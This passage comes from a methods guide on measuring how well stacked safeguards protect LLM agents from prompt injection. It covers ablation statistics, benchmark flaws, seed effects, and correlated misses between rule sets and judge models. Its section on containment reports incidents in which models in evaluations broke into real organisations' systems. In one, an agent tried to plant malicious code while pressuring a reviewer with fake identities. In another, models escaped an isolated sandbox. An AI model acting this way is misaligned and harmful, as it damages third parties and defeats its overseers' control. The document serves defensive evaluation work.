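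If the filter made no difference, each of these 14 attacks would be equally likely to change in either direction, like a coin toss. The exact McNemar test calculates how often 14 coin tosses would give a split at least as uneven as 11 to 3. With $b$ changes in one direction and $c$ in the other, where $b<c$,

$$p = \frac{2}{2^{\,b+c}}\sum_{i=0}^{b}\binom{b+c}{i} = \frac{2\,(1+14+91+364)}{16{,}384} \approx 0.057$$

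This $p$-value is just above 0.05, the usual threshold for statistical significance. If eight attacks had changed in one direction and none in the other, the rates could still have been 5% and 13%, but $p$ would have been 0.008. An experimenter should therefore report how many outcomes changed in each direction as well as the two rates.

In *Attributing Security Outcomes in LLM-Agent Evaluations*, 400 attacks on Qwen3-8B produced an 11-to-3 split when the experimenters reversed only the order of the agent's tool list and changed no safeguards.

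The test also needs at least six attacks whose outcomes change, all in the same direction, for $p$ to fall below 0.05. Shaw (2026), in *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation*, ran 43 attacks on an agent using gpt-5.6-terra, and only one succeeded when the agent had no safeguards, so no safeguard could have shown a significant benefit against those attacks.

### Repeated seeds and near-duplicate attacks

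Repeating an attack gives new information only if something relevant can vary. *Attributing Security Outcomes* ran seven open models on Agent Security Bench, using a server set up to give the same answer to the same input. When the experimenters also fixed the hash seed, a number that affects how Python orders some collections, every attack had the same outcome when repeated. *Labels Are Not Endpoints* (2026) explains more generally that identical requests to such a system are replays, and that counting them as independent cases is a statistical error called pseudoreplication.

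Changing the hash seed altered up to 17% of one agent's outcomes, but the attack success rate moved by at most 5 percentage points because most of the changes cancelled out. The seed has no security function, but it determined where the attacker's tool appeared in the agent's tool list because the benchmark added that tool through an unordered collection.

Sorting the list would make the results repeatable, but it would also bias them. The benchmark's attacker tools have capitalized names, and computers usually sort capitals before lower-case letters, so the attacker's tool would always come first. Llama-3.1-8B had an attack success rate of 48.2% with the sorted list and 29.5% with the list reversed.

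Chen, Qian and colleagues (2026) found in *Noise Floor Audit for Agent Benchmarks* that rewording a prompt without changing its meaning caused 11 to 58 times as much variation as rerunning it. They tested three commercial model services on function calling, without attacks, so the ratio may differ for prompt injection. The result still suggests that an experimenter who only reruns the same prompts will underestimate the noise.

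A better design draws several tool orders and wordings at random and uses the same ones with the safeguard on and off. The experimenter can alternate between the two configurations in case the provider changes the model during the experiment. The runs for each attack are then averaged, because running 100 attacks five times each still gives a sample of only 100 attacks.

The same reasoning applies to near-identical attacks. Ten rewordings of an instruction to forward the contract may all succeed or fail together, so they provide less evidence than ten unrelated attacks. The 400 attacks in Agent Security Bench come from only ten scenarios, with 40 attacks in each. In the comparison of the sorted and reversed tool lists on Mistral-Nemo-12B, 33 attacks succeeded only with the sorted list and 7 only with the reversed one. The McNemar test gave a corrected $p$ of 0.0002, but it treats all the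 attacks as independent.

The experimenters then treated each scenario as one unit. They added up the ten differences and compared the total with the totals they got by randomly flipping their signs. The corrected $p$ was 0.41, so the apparently strong result may have come from a few scenarios. An experimenter with near-duplicate attacks should group them before testing and do the same calculation on the groups.

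### Testing many safeguards

If a developer tests ten useless safeguards at the 5% level, and the tests are independent, there is a 40% chance that at least one will appear to have an effect. Holm's correction reduces this risk. It sorts the $p$-values from smallest to largest, multiplies the smallest by the number of tests, the next by one fewer, and so on, and stops at the first result above 0.05. In the tool-order comparison, Qwen3-8B had the fourth smallest $p$-value of seven agents, so its $p$-value of 0.057 was multiplied by four, giving about 0.23.

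The correction gets stricter as the number of tests grows. Removing each of ten safeguards alone and in every pair requires 55 comparisons with the full stack. The clearest effect then passes only if at least 12 attacks change in the same direction and none in the other, compared with six for a single test.

A stricter significance threshold makes the experimenter less likely to credit a useless safeguard but more likely to miss a useful one. The second mistake is more dangerous if the developer plans to remove every safeguard without a significant effect. Before the test, the experimenter should decide how large an effect would matter and calculate how many attacks are needed to detect it.

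Shaw calculates that an 80% chance of detecting a fall in attack success from 60% to 35% requires 62 attacks per configuration, assuming each configuration faces separate attacks. Shaw had only 43 attacks, and so treats the lack of significant differences between safeguards on gpt-5.6-terra as inconclusive. By the same formula, detecting a fall from 10% to 5% would take about 435 attacks per configuration. Running the same attacks against every configuration can reduce these numbers, but a stack of safeguards that already stops most attacks still needs a large test.

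### What zero successes in 100 attempts allows

Suppose none of 100 attacks gets through. If each attempt has the same probability $p$ of success and the attempts are independent, the chance of seeing no successes is $(1-p)^{100}$. Setting this equal to 5% gives the largest rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result:

$$(1-p)^{100}=0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad p = 1-0.05^{1/100}\approx 3\%$$

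After zero successes in $n$ attempts, the upper limit on the success rate is about $3/n$, so zero in 5,000 gives a limit of 0.06%. But if the 100 attempts were ten attacks replayed ten times each on a deterministic server, only ten results would be independent, and the limit would be 26%.

A success rate of a few percent can still be serious if an attacker can keep trying. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) gives the example of an attack that succeeds 1% of the time. The chance of at least one success is about 60% within 90 attempts and 98% within 400. At a rate of 3%, which a test with zero successes in 100 attempts can't rule out, the chance is about 95% within 100 attempts. The weaker safeguards in the output-filter experiment each leaked within 3,000 attacks, and a shorter test might have missed some of those leaks.

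Scoring errors build up in the same way. If a scorer wrongly reports success in 1% of failed attempts, and these errors are independent, it has about a 60% chance of reporting at least one false success in 90 failed attempts. An experimenter who finds one or two successes in a long test should read the traces before concluding that an attack can get past the safeguards.

### The attribution test

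*Attributing Security Outcomes* proposes a stricter test for whether a safeguard's apparent effect could be due to an irrelevant detail such as the hash seed. The experimenter runs the agent with and without the safeguard under one seed, then repeats both runs under another. For each configuration, they count the attacks whose outcome differs between the two seeds and divide by the total number of attacks. The sum of these two shares is the margin:

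$$m = I_{\text{with}} + I_{\text{without}}$$

Each changed outcome can move a configuration's attack success rate by only one attack. If another seed changed as many outcomes as the one tested, the measured effect would shift by at most $m$, even if every change went against the safeguard. The test therefore attributes an effect to the safeguard only if the effect is larger than $m$ under both seeds. A seed that changes no more outcomes than the one tested could not account for the sign of an effect that large.

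The paper applies the test to three safeguards on each of six open models, for 18 combinations. All three safeguards change the prompt. Instructional prevention puts a warning around the user's task, the sandwich defence repeats the task after every tool result, and delimiters mark where the task begins and ends. The margins ranged from 3.2 to 25.8 points, and five effects passed the test. The table shows those five effects and three of the sandwich defence results. Negative numbers indicate a fall in attack success.

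| Safeguard | Model | Effect under each seed, in points | Margin | Passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructional prevention | Mistral-Nemo-12B | −26.2, −25.1 | 6.2 | Yes |
| Instructional prevention | Llama-3.1-8B | −23.0, −21.2 | 20.2 | Yes |
| Instructional prevention | Qwen3.5-9B | −10.0, −8.5 | 5.0 | Yes |
| Delimiters | Qwen3.5-9B | −8.2, −8.5 | 5.2 | Yes |
| Delimiters | Qwen3-8B | +18.0, +20.5 | 8.0 | Yes |
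| Sandwich | Qwen3-32B | −18.5, −16.0 | 21.0 | No |
| Sandwich | Llama-3.1-8B | −4.5, −1.8 | 25.8 | No |
| Sandwich | Qwen3-8B | −3.0, −2.2 | 3.2 | No |

In one of the five results, delimiters made attacks on Qwen3-8B more successful. The result for instructional prevention on Llama-3.1-8B is the least certain, because it does not hold if the margin is based on the two seeds that differed most on the unprotected agent.

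The sandwich defence didn't pass the test on any model, but it may still have an effect. On Qwen3-32B it lowered attack success by at least 16 points under both seeds, while the unprotected agent's rate varied by only 1.8 points across four seeds. It failed there because the test assumes that all the changed outcomes could go in the same direction. This is pessimistic for random seeds, but it can happen when other details of the setup change. When the experimenters sorted Llama-3.1-8B's tool list, 84 of the 93 changed outcomes went the same way.

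To look for smaller effects, the experimenters drew eight random tool orders and tested each with and without the sandwich defence. On Llama-3.1-8B, the defence lowered attack success under all eight, by 4.8 points on average. If the defence had no effect, the chance of all eight differences having the same sign would be $2/2^8$, or 0.008, which becomes 0.016 after correction for two comparisons. They had chosen this analysis in advance. In the other comparison, on Qwen3.5-9B, they found no clear effect.

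Averaging runs over several orders can detect much smaller effects than comparing single runs. In a simulation with Llama-3.1-8B, the experimenters added an artificial safeguard that lowered attack success by 3 points. A test on averages of six runs per configuration detected the effect every time, while a McNemar test on single runs detected it 29.5% of the time. Developers ablating their own stack will usually learn more from the averaged test. The margin test is better for published results, where someone with an interest in the outcome may have chosen the seed.

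The margins cover only the hash seed, and the six models are fairly small. Repeating the same run on two Gemini models that Google serves through an API changed 8.1% and 13.8% of the outcomes, so the experimenters couldn't separate the seed's effect from the service's own variation. An experimenter using such a service has to measure this variation first by running the same configuration twice.

### Attacks that fail because the agent stops acting

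A safeguard's effect can pass the attribution test without making the agent safer at its job. Instructional prevention had its largest effect on Mistral-Nemo-12B, but in 76 of the 110 attacks it appeared to stop, the protected agent never called a tool.

In this benchmark an attack can succeed only if the agent calls a tool, so the attack success rate is the product of two numbers:

$$\text{ASR} = P(\text{agent acts}) \times P(\text{attack succeeds} \mid \text{agent acts})$$

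The paper reports both for three of the attributed effects under one seed. In each table cell, the first number is without the safeguard and the second is with it.

| Model and safeguard | Agent acts | Attack succeeds if agent acts | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Nemo-12B, instructional prevention | 94.6%, 40.8% | 32.8%, 11.9% | 31.0%, 4.9% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, delimiters | 80.8%, 44.2% | 24.5%, 26.0% | 19.8%, 11.5% |
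| Qwen3-8B, delimiters | 50.2%, 82.5% | 19.4%, 33.6% | 9.8%, 27.8% |

On Mistral-Nemo-12B, the agent acted less often, and attacks succeeded less often when it did act. On Qwen3.5-9B, the whole improvement came from the agent acting less often. On Qwen3-8B, delimiters made the agent more active, which partly explains why more attacks succeeded. The figures in the middle column may be skewed because the cases where a protected agent still acts may be easier or harder to attack than the rest.

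Measuring benign utility, the agent's success rate on ordinary tasks, usually reveals when a safeguard has made the agent stop acting. Under instructional prevention, Llama-3.1-8B's benign utility fell from 50.5% to 17.0%. But Mistral-Nemo-12B completed only 2.3% of its ordinary tasks with or without the safeguard, so its benign utility did not show that it had stopped acting. Ablation results should therefore also include how often the agent makes at least one tool call.

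### Whether the attack success rate measures attacks

Repeating a test doesn't help if the test measures the wrong thing. Shaw audited a prompt-injection benchmark and found that 39 of its 43 malicious instructions never reached the agent's environment. The software placed an instruction only if a free-text field matched one of four fixed phrases. Otherwise it continued without an error, and it still counted all 43 instructions as attacks.

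The benchmark also counted an attack as successful whenever the agent used the tool the attacker needed, even for another purpose. An agent that ignored the attacker but ran an ordinary database query for the user could count as compromised. Shaw scored the same traces by both rules, and the attack success rate fell from 21.7% to 1.2% when success required the attacker's specific action. One model's rate, previously reported as 62.8%, was 0% in Shaw's corrected tests, although the model reached the planted text in 41 of the 43 attacks. These attacks were fixed in advance, so the result doesn't show that the model would resist an attacker who adapted.

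Another sign of trouble was a high false alarm rate for the agent with no safeguards, because that agent had nothing that could raise a false alarm. The benchmark had counted missing files and other technical errors as legitimate actions blocked by a safeguard. Running the unprotected agent is an easy way to detect this mistake. Shaw's replacement software also does not start a test if the planted text has no valid location, if the user's task would never lead the agent to it, or if the attacker's goal is impossible in that environment.

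Runs that break down need their own category. *GreyZone* notes that a delivery failure or a timeout isn't evidence that the agent resisted. With delimiters on, Mistral-Nemo-12B's message format caused up to 71 of 400 requests to fail before the model answered. The benchmark counted these as failed attacks and reported an attack success rate of 30.0%, almost the same as the 30.5% without delimiters. In the 320 cases that reached the model in every run, delimiters raised the rate from 30.3% to 35.6%. That rise is within the margin of the attribution test, but the original figures did not show it.

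Even when the software works, the attack set and the scorer may not match the claim. One study reported its highest attack success rate, over 80%, for requests about political activities. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) argues that many of these prompts didn't ask for anything harmful, so answering them wasn't a security failure. Similarly, if some of the "attacks" in an ablation asked the agent for harmless actions, a safeguard that correctly allowed them would seem to have missed attacks.

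Studies also define success differently. Shahriar and colleagues found one metric that counts a malicious record entering the agent's memory as a success, and another that counts an attack as successful if any of several versions of a prompt works. They ask researchers to state the denominator and success condition for every rate, and to report whether the attack achieved its final goal whenever they report an earlier stage. *Threat-Preserving Representation Sensitivity in Agent-Security Benchmarks* reports two rates for the same runs, one that counts every harmful tool call and one that excludes runs where the agent also refused. The first rate is more relevant to a safeguard meant to prevent harm if the call itself does the damage.

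*Attack success rate is not a number* (Pathade, Pawar and Patil, 2026) examines measurement validity in agent security. According to the summary in *Attributing Security Outcomes in LLM-Agent Evaluations*, it found that most papers report neither variance nor repeated runs, and that single runs can rank safeguards in the wrong order.

### Keeping tests contained

An ablation, like a shadow run, lets through attacks that the stack would normally stop. The safest approach is to give the agent stubbed tools, which accept the same calls as the real ones but act only on a simulated environment. A stubbed email tool records the message and its recipient and reports that it was sent, but nothing leaves the machine. Shaw's software gives each test its own mailbox, files and database. A command to delete records deletes them from that test's database, so the experimenter can see the damage, and the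 next test starts with a fresh copy.

Stubs work well when the experimenter knows which tools the agent will use. An agent that can run code may find other ways to reach the outside world, so its machine also needs network isolation. Two cases that became public in July 2026 show why the experimenter has to verify this isolation.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the first. The company was testing how well its Claude models could attack simulated systems, without the classifiers and monitoring it normally deploys. The prompt told the models that they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding with an outside testing partner had left a connection open. In six runs, the models reached the internet and broke into the real systems of three organisations. Anthropic found these runs by reviewing 141,006 transcripts. The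 two organisations it had been able to contact hadn't noticed the intrusions.

The models mostly treated the real systems as part of the exercise. In one case, the fictional target had the same name as a real website. Telling an agent that it is isolated doesn't stop it from reaching real systems, and may make it less careful. Anthropic says that checking every route to the internet before the tests and monitoring the logs in real time would have helped.

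In the second case, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) left the internet connection open on purpose while testing seven models on simulated networks in 122 runs. It had also switched off the developers' cyber classifiers to measure what the models could do. AISI's *Incident Report* identifies 19 actions outside the scope of the test, in 10 of the runs. Seventeen were by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious incident, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to pressure its reviewer. The reviewer refused the code, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

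AISI's security team noticed the unusual traffic through general monitoring, since the test had no live monitoring of its own. The institute now requires a justification for internet access and is adding finer network controls and monitoring that can block actions during a test.

An experimenter can apply the same precautions to an ablation. The network should block outgoing connections by default, and the experimenter should test the block from inside the test machine before removing any safeguards. Someone also needs to watch the runs and be able to stop them. A capable model can escape even a closed environment. Anthropic began its review after OpenAI disclosed that OpenAI's models had escaped from an isolated test by exploiting an unknown software flaw.

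Containment also helps keep test runs independent of each other. In AISI's test, one agent left accounts and files on a public website, and later agents found and used them. The 10 runs with unsanctioned actions therefore don't give a reliable estimate of how often such behaviour would occur. Resetting the environment after every run prevents agents from using what earlier runs left behind.

### Safeguards off, with no matching run

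Anthropic writes that the safeguards on its public models "would have blocked the behaviors identified". This may well be true, but the company doesn't report running the same tasks with those safeguards on. AISI's report also has no matching runs with the classifiers on. Both cases show what some models did without certain safeguards, but a paired comparison also needs runs with them on, which could have shown the same actions, different ones or none.

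Anthropic could test its claim by replaying the six runs in a simulated network, as Jia and colleagues did with theirs. Each run would be restarted from just before the agent first left the intended target, several times with the safeguards on and several times with them off. Applying the classifiers to the saved transcripts would take less work, but it would only show whether they flag the harmful steps, not what the agent would do after a block.

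The replays would also need to record where the safeguards intervened. A classifier designed to refuse hacking requests might stop the exercise at the first step. The real organisations would then be safe, but the result would not show whether the classifier can distinguish an authorised target from an unauthorised one.

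## Whether safeguards miss the same attacks

A developer who can't test every combination of safeguards can multiply their miss rates to estimate how many attacks get past all of them, but only if the safeguards fail independently. This means that an attack that gets past one safeguard is no more likely than any other attack to get past the next. If a filter and a judge each miss 10% of attacks and fail independently, 1% of attacks get past both. A third independent safeguard with the same miss rate would reduce this to 0.1%. This calculation is a common reason for stacking safeguards.

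Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, tested whether safeguards miss the same dangerous actions that an agent might propose. A set of rules missed 13.4% of the actions and a judge model missed 10.5%. If their misses were independent, both would miss 1.4% of the actions, and they both missed 1.3%. But when two judge models each missed 10.5%, both missed 5.2% of the actions, nearly five times the 1.1% expected if their misses were independent.

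### The joint miss rate and the correlation φ

A joint miss is an attack that every safeguard in a chosen group fails to stop. If safeguards $i$ and $j$ have miss rates $p_i$ and $p_j$, their joint miss rate is

$$P_{ij} = p_i\,p_j + \varphi_{ij}\sqrt{p_i(1-p_i)\,p_j(1-p_j)}$$

The first term is the multiplication prediction. The second corrects it using φ (phi), the correlation between the two safeguards' misses. φ is 0 if the misses are independent, positive if the safeguards tend to miss the same attacks, and negative if each tends to stop what the other misses. The formula is exact because it only rearranges the definition of φ. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) gives an equivalent formula for two programs that perform the same task.

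In the email example, F and J each miss 30 of the 100 attacks, and both miss attacks 81 to 100. Their joint miss rate is therefore 20%, compared with a prediction of 9%, and

$$\varphi_{FJ} = \frac{0.20-0.09}{0.21} \approx 0.52$$

The better the safeguards are, the more a given correlation distorts the prediction. Two independent safeguards that each miss 1% of attacks would together miss 0.01%. With a φ of only 0.1, they would together miss about 0.11%, eleven times as many.

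φ can reach 1 only if the two miss rates are equal. L misses 75 attacks and F misses 30, so F must stop at least 45 of the attacks that L misses, and φ can't exceed 0.38 for this pair. A low φ between a strong safeguard and a weak one may therefore still mean that they overlap almost as much as they can. For three or more safeguards, the pairwise correlations don't determine the joint miss rate, so the experimenter has to count the joint misses directly.

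False alarms combine differently from misses, because a false alarm from either safeguard is enough to block a harmless action. Two safeguards that each wrongly block 4% of harmless actions together block 7.8% if their errors are independent, but only 4% if they make the same errors. Overlap therefore reduces the total number of false alarms, even though it increases the number of missed attacks.

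### Multiplication-equivalent layers

Yang converts the joint miss rate into a number of layers. Suppose a group $G$ of safeguards has the joint miss rate $P$, and $g$ is the geometric mean of their individual miss rates. The number of multiplication-equivalent layers is

$$n = \frac{\ln P}{\ln g}, \qquad g = \Big(\prod_{i\in G} p_i\Big)^{1/|G|}$$

This is the number of independent safeguards, each with miss rate $g$, that would produce the same joint miss rate. Two independent safeguards score 2. Ecologists similarly describe a habitat's diversity as an equivalent number of equally common species.

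The lowest possible score is

$$n_{\min} = \frac{\ln(\min_i p_i)}{\ln g}$$

A group has this score when its overlap is complete, meaning that every attack missed by the best safeguard also gets past all the others. This floor is 1 if the miss rates are equal and higher if they differ. The three pairs in the email example score as follows:

| Pair | Predicted joint miss rate | Actual joint miss rate | φ | Layers | Floor |
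|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F and J | 9% | 20% | 0.52 | 1.34 | 1.00 |
| F and L | 22.5% | 5% | −0.88 | 4.02 | 1.61 |
| J and L | 22.5% | 15% | −0.38 | 2.54 | 1.61 |

Together, F and J count as about a third of a layer more than either alone. F and L score above 2 because each is less likely to miss an attack if the other misses it. F catches most attacks by their wording, and L catches most of the rest by their recipient.

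A pair can score 2 even when one safeguard stops nothing. The warning banner W misses every attack, so adding it to F leaves the joint miss rate at 30%. The geometric mean of the two miss rates, 30% and 100%, is about 55%, which gives the pair a score of exactly 2. The floor for this pair is also 2, so the score gives no information about independence. Yang therefore reports the floor next to each score and where the score falls between the floor (0) and full independence (1).

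The score can also fall when the stack is no worse. Adding J to F and L leaves the joint miss rate at 5% but lowers the score from 4.0 to 3.3. This happens because J has a lower miss rate than the average of F and L, and the formula gives a lower score when the safeguards are individually better but their joint miss rate stays the same. The score helps a developer compare how much safeguards overlap, but the joint miss rate determines how many attacks succeed.

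### Twenty-seven programs for one task

Agent developers hope that different safeguards will miss different attacks, much as software engineers hoped that separately written programs would fail on different inputs. In multi-version programming, several teams write a program to the same specification without talking to each other. The system runs all the versions and takes a majority vote, so it should fail only if most versions fail at once. The expected gain in reliability depends on the versions failing independently.

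*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) reports a direct test. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an anti-missile interceptor. Each version had to pass 200 random tests to enter the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran every version on the same million random inputs and compared the answers with those of a heavily tested reference program.

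Each version was very reliable on its own. Six never failed, and the worst was right on 99% of the inputs. But two or more versions failed together on 1,255 inputs, when independent failures at the same individual rates would have produced only about 127. On two inputs, eight versions failed. Knight and Leveson rejected independence at the 99% confidence level. The students' shared training at one university could not explain the result, because versions from different universities also failed together.

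Some of the programmers made the same mistake in testing whether three points lie on a straight line. A program can do this by checking whether the angle between them is 0 or 180 degrees, and these programmers forgot the second case. The fault caused 231 failures in one version and 37 in another, and all 37 were on inputs where the first version also failed. The first version therefore gave no protection on the inputs where this fault made the second fail.

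The same mistake doesn't always produce the same failures. Four programmers' versions of a program compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives wrong results in borderline cases because of rounding. The fault caused between 71 and 206 failures per version, but made more than one version fail on the same input only eight times. Finding the same weakness in two safeguards therefore doesn't show how many attacks both miss. An experimenter needs to compare the attacks that each one misses.

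The program was short, at most 1,004 lines, and most of the programmers had less than a year of work experience. Knight and Leveson write that the result may not extend to other applications, and they reject the conclusion that multiple versions are useless. Littlewood and colleagues point out that majority votes among three of the versions were, on average, about ten times as reliable as single versions. But some groups of three were less reliable than some single versions, so a developer has to measure the group actually in use.

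### Difficult inputs and different methods

Two safeguards can fail together even if nobody copied anything and they share no fault. A model published by Eckhardt and Lee in 1985, which Littlewood and colleagues explain, needs only the assumption that some inputs are harder than others. Let $\theta(x)$ be the probability that a randomly chosen version fails on input $x$. Two separately developed versions fail independently on any given input, so both fail on $x$ with probability $\theta(x)^2$. Averaging over all inputs gives

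$$P(\text{both fail}) = \mathbb{E}[\theta(X)]^2 + \mathrm{Var}[\theta(X)]$$

The variance can't be negative, so the joint failure rate is at least the product of the individual failure rates. It equals that product only if every input is equally difficult.

For example, suppose 90% of attacks are easy and each of two judges misses 5% of them, while 10% are hard and each judge misses 55% of those. Each judge misses 10% of attacks overall. Even though neither judge's verdict on a given attack depends on the other's, both judges miss $0.9 \times 0.05^2 + 0.1 \times 0.55^2 = 3.25\%$ of attacks, more than three times the predicted 1%. The pair gives about as much protection as 1.5 independent layers.

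A developer can try to avoid this by using different methods, so that what is hard for one safeguard is easy for the other. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to this case. With methods $A$ and $B$, the joint failure rate is

$$P(\text{both fail}) = \mathbb{E}[\theta_A(X)]\,\mathbb{E}[\theta_B(X)] + \mathrm{Cov}[\theta_A(X),\theta_B(X)]$$

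The covariance is negative if the inputs that are hard for one method tend to be easy for the other. The pair, like F and L, then does better than it would if the two methods failed independently. Littlewood and colleagues doubt that anyone could justify assuming a negative covariance for a real system. Even with a positive covariance, two different methods should do better on average than two versions built with one method, if the individual failure rates are the same.

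If the failure rates differ, the developer has to weigh how many attacks each safeguard stops alone against how much its misses differ from those of the safeguard already in place. For a developer who already has F, L is a better second safeguard than J, although J stops more attacks alone. But a safeguard very different from F may be so weak that it stops fewer of the attacks F misses than a second filter would.

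Littlewood and Miller also found that when a system needs only one version to work, spreading the versions evenly across the available methods is best, other things being equal. With five versions and three methods, a split of two, two and one is better than three, one and one. This applies to a stack in which any safeguard can block an attack. It doesn't apply to majority votes, where using different methods can make the system less reliable. A developer who requires two of three judges to agree before blocking, perhaps to reduce false alarms, therefore can't assume that three different judges are better than three similar ones.

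### Common causes and the beta factor

Hardware engineers often summarise shared failures with the beta factor, β. Littlewood (1996), in *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures*, defines β as the probability that, when one channel of a backup system fails, the others have also failed from a common cause. He cites earlier estimates between 0.07 and 0.4. In his example, a system needs two of its three components to work and may fail at most once in 1,000 demands. Each component could fail 18 times in 1,000 demands if failures were independent, but only about 5 times once realistic common causes are included.

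An agent's safeguards can also fail together because they share a service or code. If two judges run on the same provider and the stack fails open, an outage would disable both, however different their verdicts normally are. Similarly, a bug in the code that several rules use to read an action's recipient could make all of them fail. An ablation done while the provider is working would not reveal the risk from an outage, so a developer also has to look for services and code that the safeguards share.

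β is easy to confuse with the share of one safeguard's misses that another also misses. For the two judges that each missed 10.5% of Yang's actions, this share was about half, or 29 of 59. Some of those joint misses would have happened by chance, and others may be due to difficult cases rather than a shared fault.

Littlewood questions whether β stays constant as components improve. Testing might remove faults in a single component more easily than faults that all components share, which would raise the proportion of shared failures. He found little hard evidence either way. A developer who improves a judge therefore can't assume that joint misses will fall in proportion to the judge's own misses.

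### A rule set and four judges

Yang's experiment compares safeguards that use different methods with safeguards that use similar ones. It used 1,119 agent actions, such as shell commands and changes to cloud settings, of which 560 were labelled as ones to block, 379 as ones to allow and 180 as ones that deserve only a warning. It tested a rule set of 174 text patterns, which uses no language model, and four language-model judges. The judges were GPT-5.5 and three Claude models, requested as Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 5 and Opus 5.

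Every safeguard gave a verdict on every action separately, which avoids masking. Possible verdicts were "allow", "warn", "block" and "review", which sends the action to a person. Under the strict definition, any verdict other than "block" on a dangerous action counts as a miss. Under the other definition, which Yang calls primary, "review" counts as a catch. The strict results were:

| Stack | Joint misses out of 560 | φ | Layers | Floor |
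|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two judges (six pairs) | 27 to 53 | 0.33 to 0.60 | 1.22 to 1.44 | 1.02 to 1.17 |
| All four judges | 19 | – | 1.65 | 1.13 |
| Rules and one judge (four pairs) | 7 to 14 | −0.03 to 0.05 | 1.86 to 2.09 | 1.01 to 1.09 |
| Rules and all four judges | 2 | – | 2.77 | 1.14 |

Adding a second judge provided less than half a layer of protection, while combining the rules with a judge provided nearly as much protection as expected from multiplying their miss rates. Under this definition, the rules combined with any one judge missed fewer dangerous actions than all four judges combined. The correlation was statistically significant for all six pairs of judges, but for none of the four pairs that combined the rules with a judge.

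Using judges from different companies did little to make their errors independent. Yang tested a fifth judge, from DeepSeek, on 431 of the dangerous actions. Its pairs with the other judges scored 1.26 to 1.34 layers, about the same as pairs of Claude models, while its pair with the rules scored 1.83.

Yang also tested whether the judges overlapped because disguised commands deceive them all or because some actions are hard to judge, as in the Eckhardt and Lee model. Two judges failed together less often on actions with encoded or indirect commands than on other actions, which doesn't support the first explanation. These comparisons rest on at most three joint misses. To estimate difficulty for a given pair, Yang counted how many of the other safeguards missed each action. Difficulty explained between 31.8% and 61.8% of the excess joint misses, depending on how a miss was defined and whether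 the difficulty estimate included the rules. Yang concludes that these data can't determine what share difficulty explains, and that the unexplained remainder isn't evidence of a shared fault.

### Whether the rules and judges are independent

A real association can fail to reach statistical significance, especially with so few joint misses. Yang used an equivalence test, which requires evidence that any association is small. The test uses the odds ratio, which is the odds that a judge misses an action the rules also miss, divided by the odds that it misses an action the rules catch. A ratio of 1 means no association. The test required the ratio's 90% confidence interval to lie between 0.5 and 2.

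No pair passed. For the rules and GPT-5.5, under the primary definition, the interval ran from 0.31 to 10.02, so the data are compatible with anything from a moderate negative association to a very strong positive one. Yang also set a looser test, which required the absolute value of φ to be below 0.30. All four pairs that included the rules passed it, but so did the pair of GPT-5.5 and Sonnet, whose odds ratio is above 8. Yang had included pairs of judges to check the test, and rejected it because this pair passed.

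Combining the three sets of actions also may make the rules and judges look more independent than they are. One set of 300 was used to tune the rules. The project team later wrote another 630, but added new rules when one of these actions exposed a gap. On the remaining 189, which mostly involved cloud services and software infrastructure, the rules missed 52.9% of the dangerous actions, compared with about 6% on each of the other sets.

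Under the primary definition, each judge missed at most four of the 87 dangerous actions in this held-out set. It was therefore the judges' best set and the rules' worst, which lowers the correlation in the combined data. When Yang compared actions only within the same set, the odds ratios for the rules and each judge ranged from 1.74 to 3.96. None was significant, but all four suggest some overlap in what the rules and judges miss. When each set is analysed alone, the confidence intervals for pairs that include the rules also overlap with those for pairs of judges, so the two kinds of pair are clearly separated only in the combined data.

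A test on another team's data, 558 risky code snippets from the RedCode benchmark, gave a weaker result. The rules missed 431 snippets and the judges missed between 336 and 407. Pairs that included the rules scored 0.43 to 0.49 on Yang's scale, only about halfway from complete overlap to independence. Pairs of judges scored 0.11 to 0.19, so the pairs with rules were again closer to independence, but the rules and judges still shared many misses.

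Yang also developed the software that contains the rules, and its project supplied all three of the original sets of actions, which makes the RedCode result particularly useful. The safest reading is that a rule set overlaps less with a judge than another judge does, and that how much less depends on the attacks. The study compares only one type of rule with general-purpose chat models, so it can't show whether other deterministic safeguards, such as permission checks, would do as well. It also didn't test attackers who adapt to the safeguards, and someone who knows both could search for actions that both miss.

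### Better alone, no better in the stack

A safeguard's accuracy alone was a poor guide to what it added to a stack. Yang added a pack of rules for cloud services to the rule set, which lowered the rule set's strict miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%. Yang then measured how many dangerous actions different additions would catch after three judges had missed them. The table gives the total over all four ways to choose three judges from four, so an action can count more than once.

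| Addition to three judges | Miss rate alone | Extra catches, strict | Extra catches, primary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule set | 13.9% | 86 | 31 |
| Rule set with cloud pack | 11.1% | 86 | 31 |
| Fourth judge | 13.3%* | 22 | 21 |
| List of 50 patterns | 85.7% | 9 | 2 |

*Average of the four judges, under the strict definition.

The cloud pack improved the rule set by a fifth but did not increase the combined coverage of the rules and judges. On the held-out set, all four judges also caught every action that the pack newly caught, so the pack was redundant for those actions in this stack. The list of 50 patterns missed most of the dangerous actions but caught a few that the judges missed.

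On the held-out set, the pack also lowered the number of layers for the rules and Opus from 2.05 to 1.88, although the number of joint misses stayed the same. The rules now missed fewer attacks on their own, so the expected number of joint misses in the formula fell, as it did when J joined F and L. A developer looking only at the number of layers could conclude that the pack had weakened the stack.

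Yang sensibly recommends choosing safeguards that work in different ways and then measuring the whole stack. The cloud pack shows that a better safeguard can add nothing, but a single example doesn't establish that this usually happens when someone adds rules.

### What counts as stopping an action

Some conclusions depended on how Yang scored "review" verdicts. GPT-5.5 sent 47 of the 560 dangerous actions to human review, compared with 2 to 17 for the other judges and 3 for the rules. Yang lists five conclusions that changed with the scoring:

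| Measurement | "Review" counts as caught | "Review" counts as missed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5's miss rate alone | 1.4% | 9.8% |
| φ between GPT-5.5 and the other judges | 0.15 to 0.25 | At least 0.33 |
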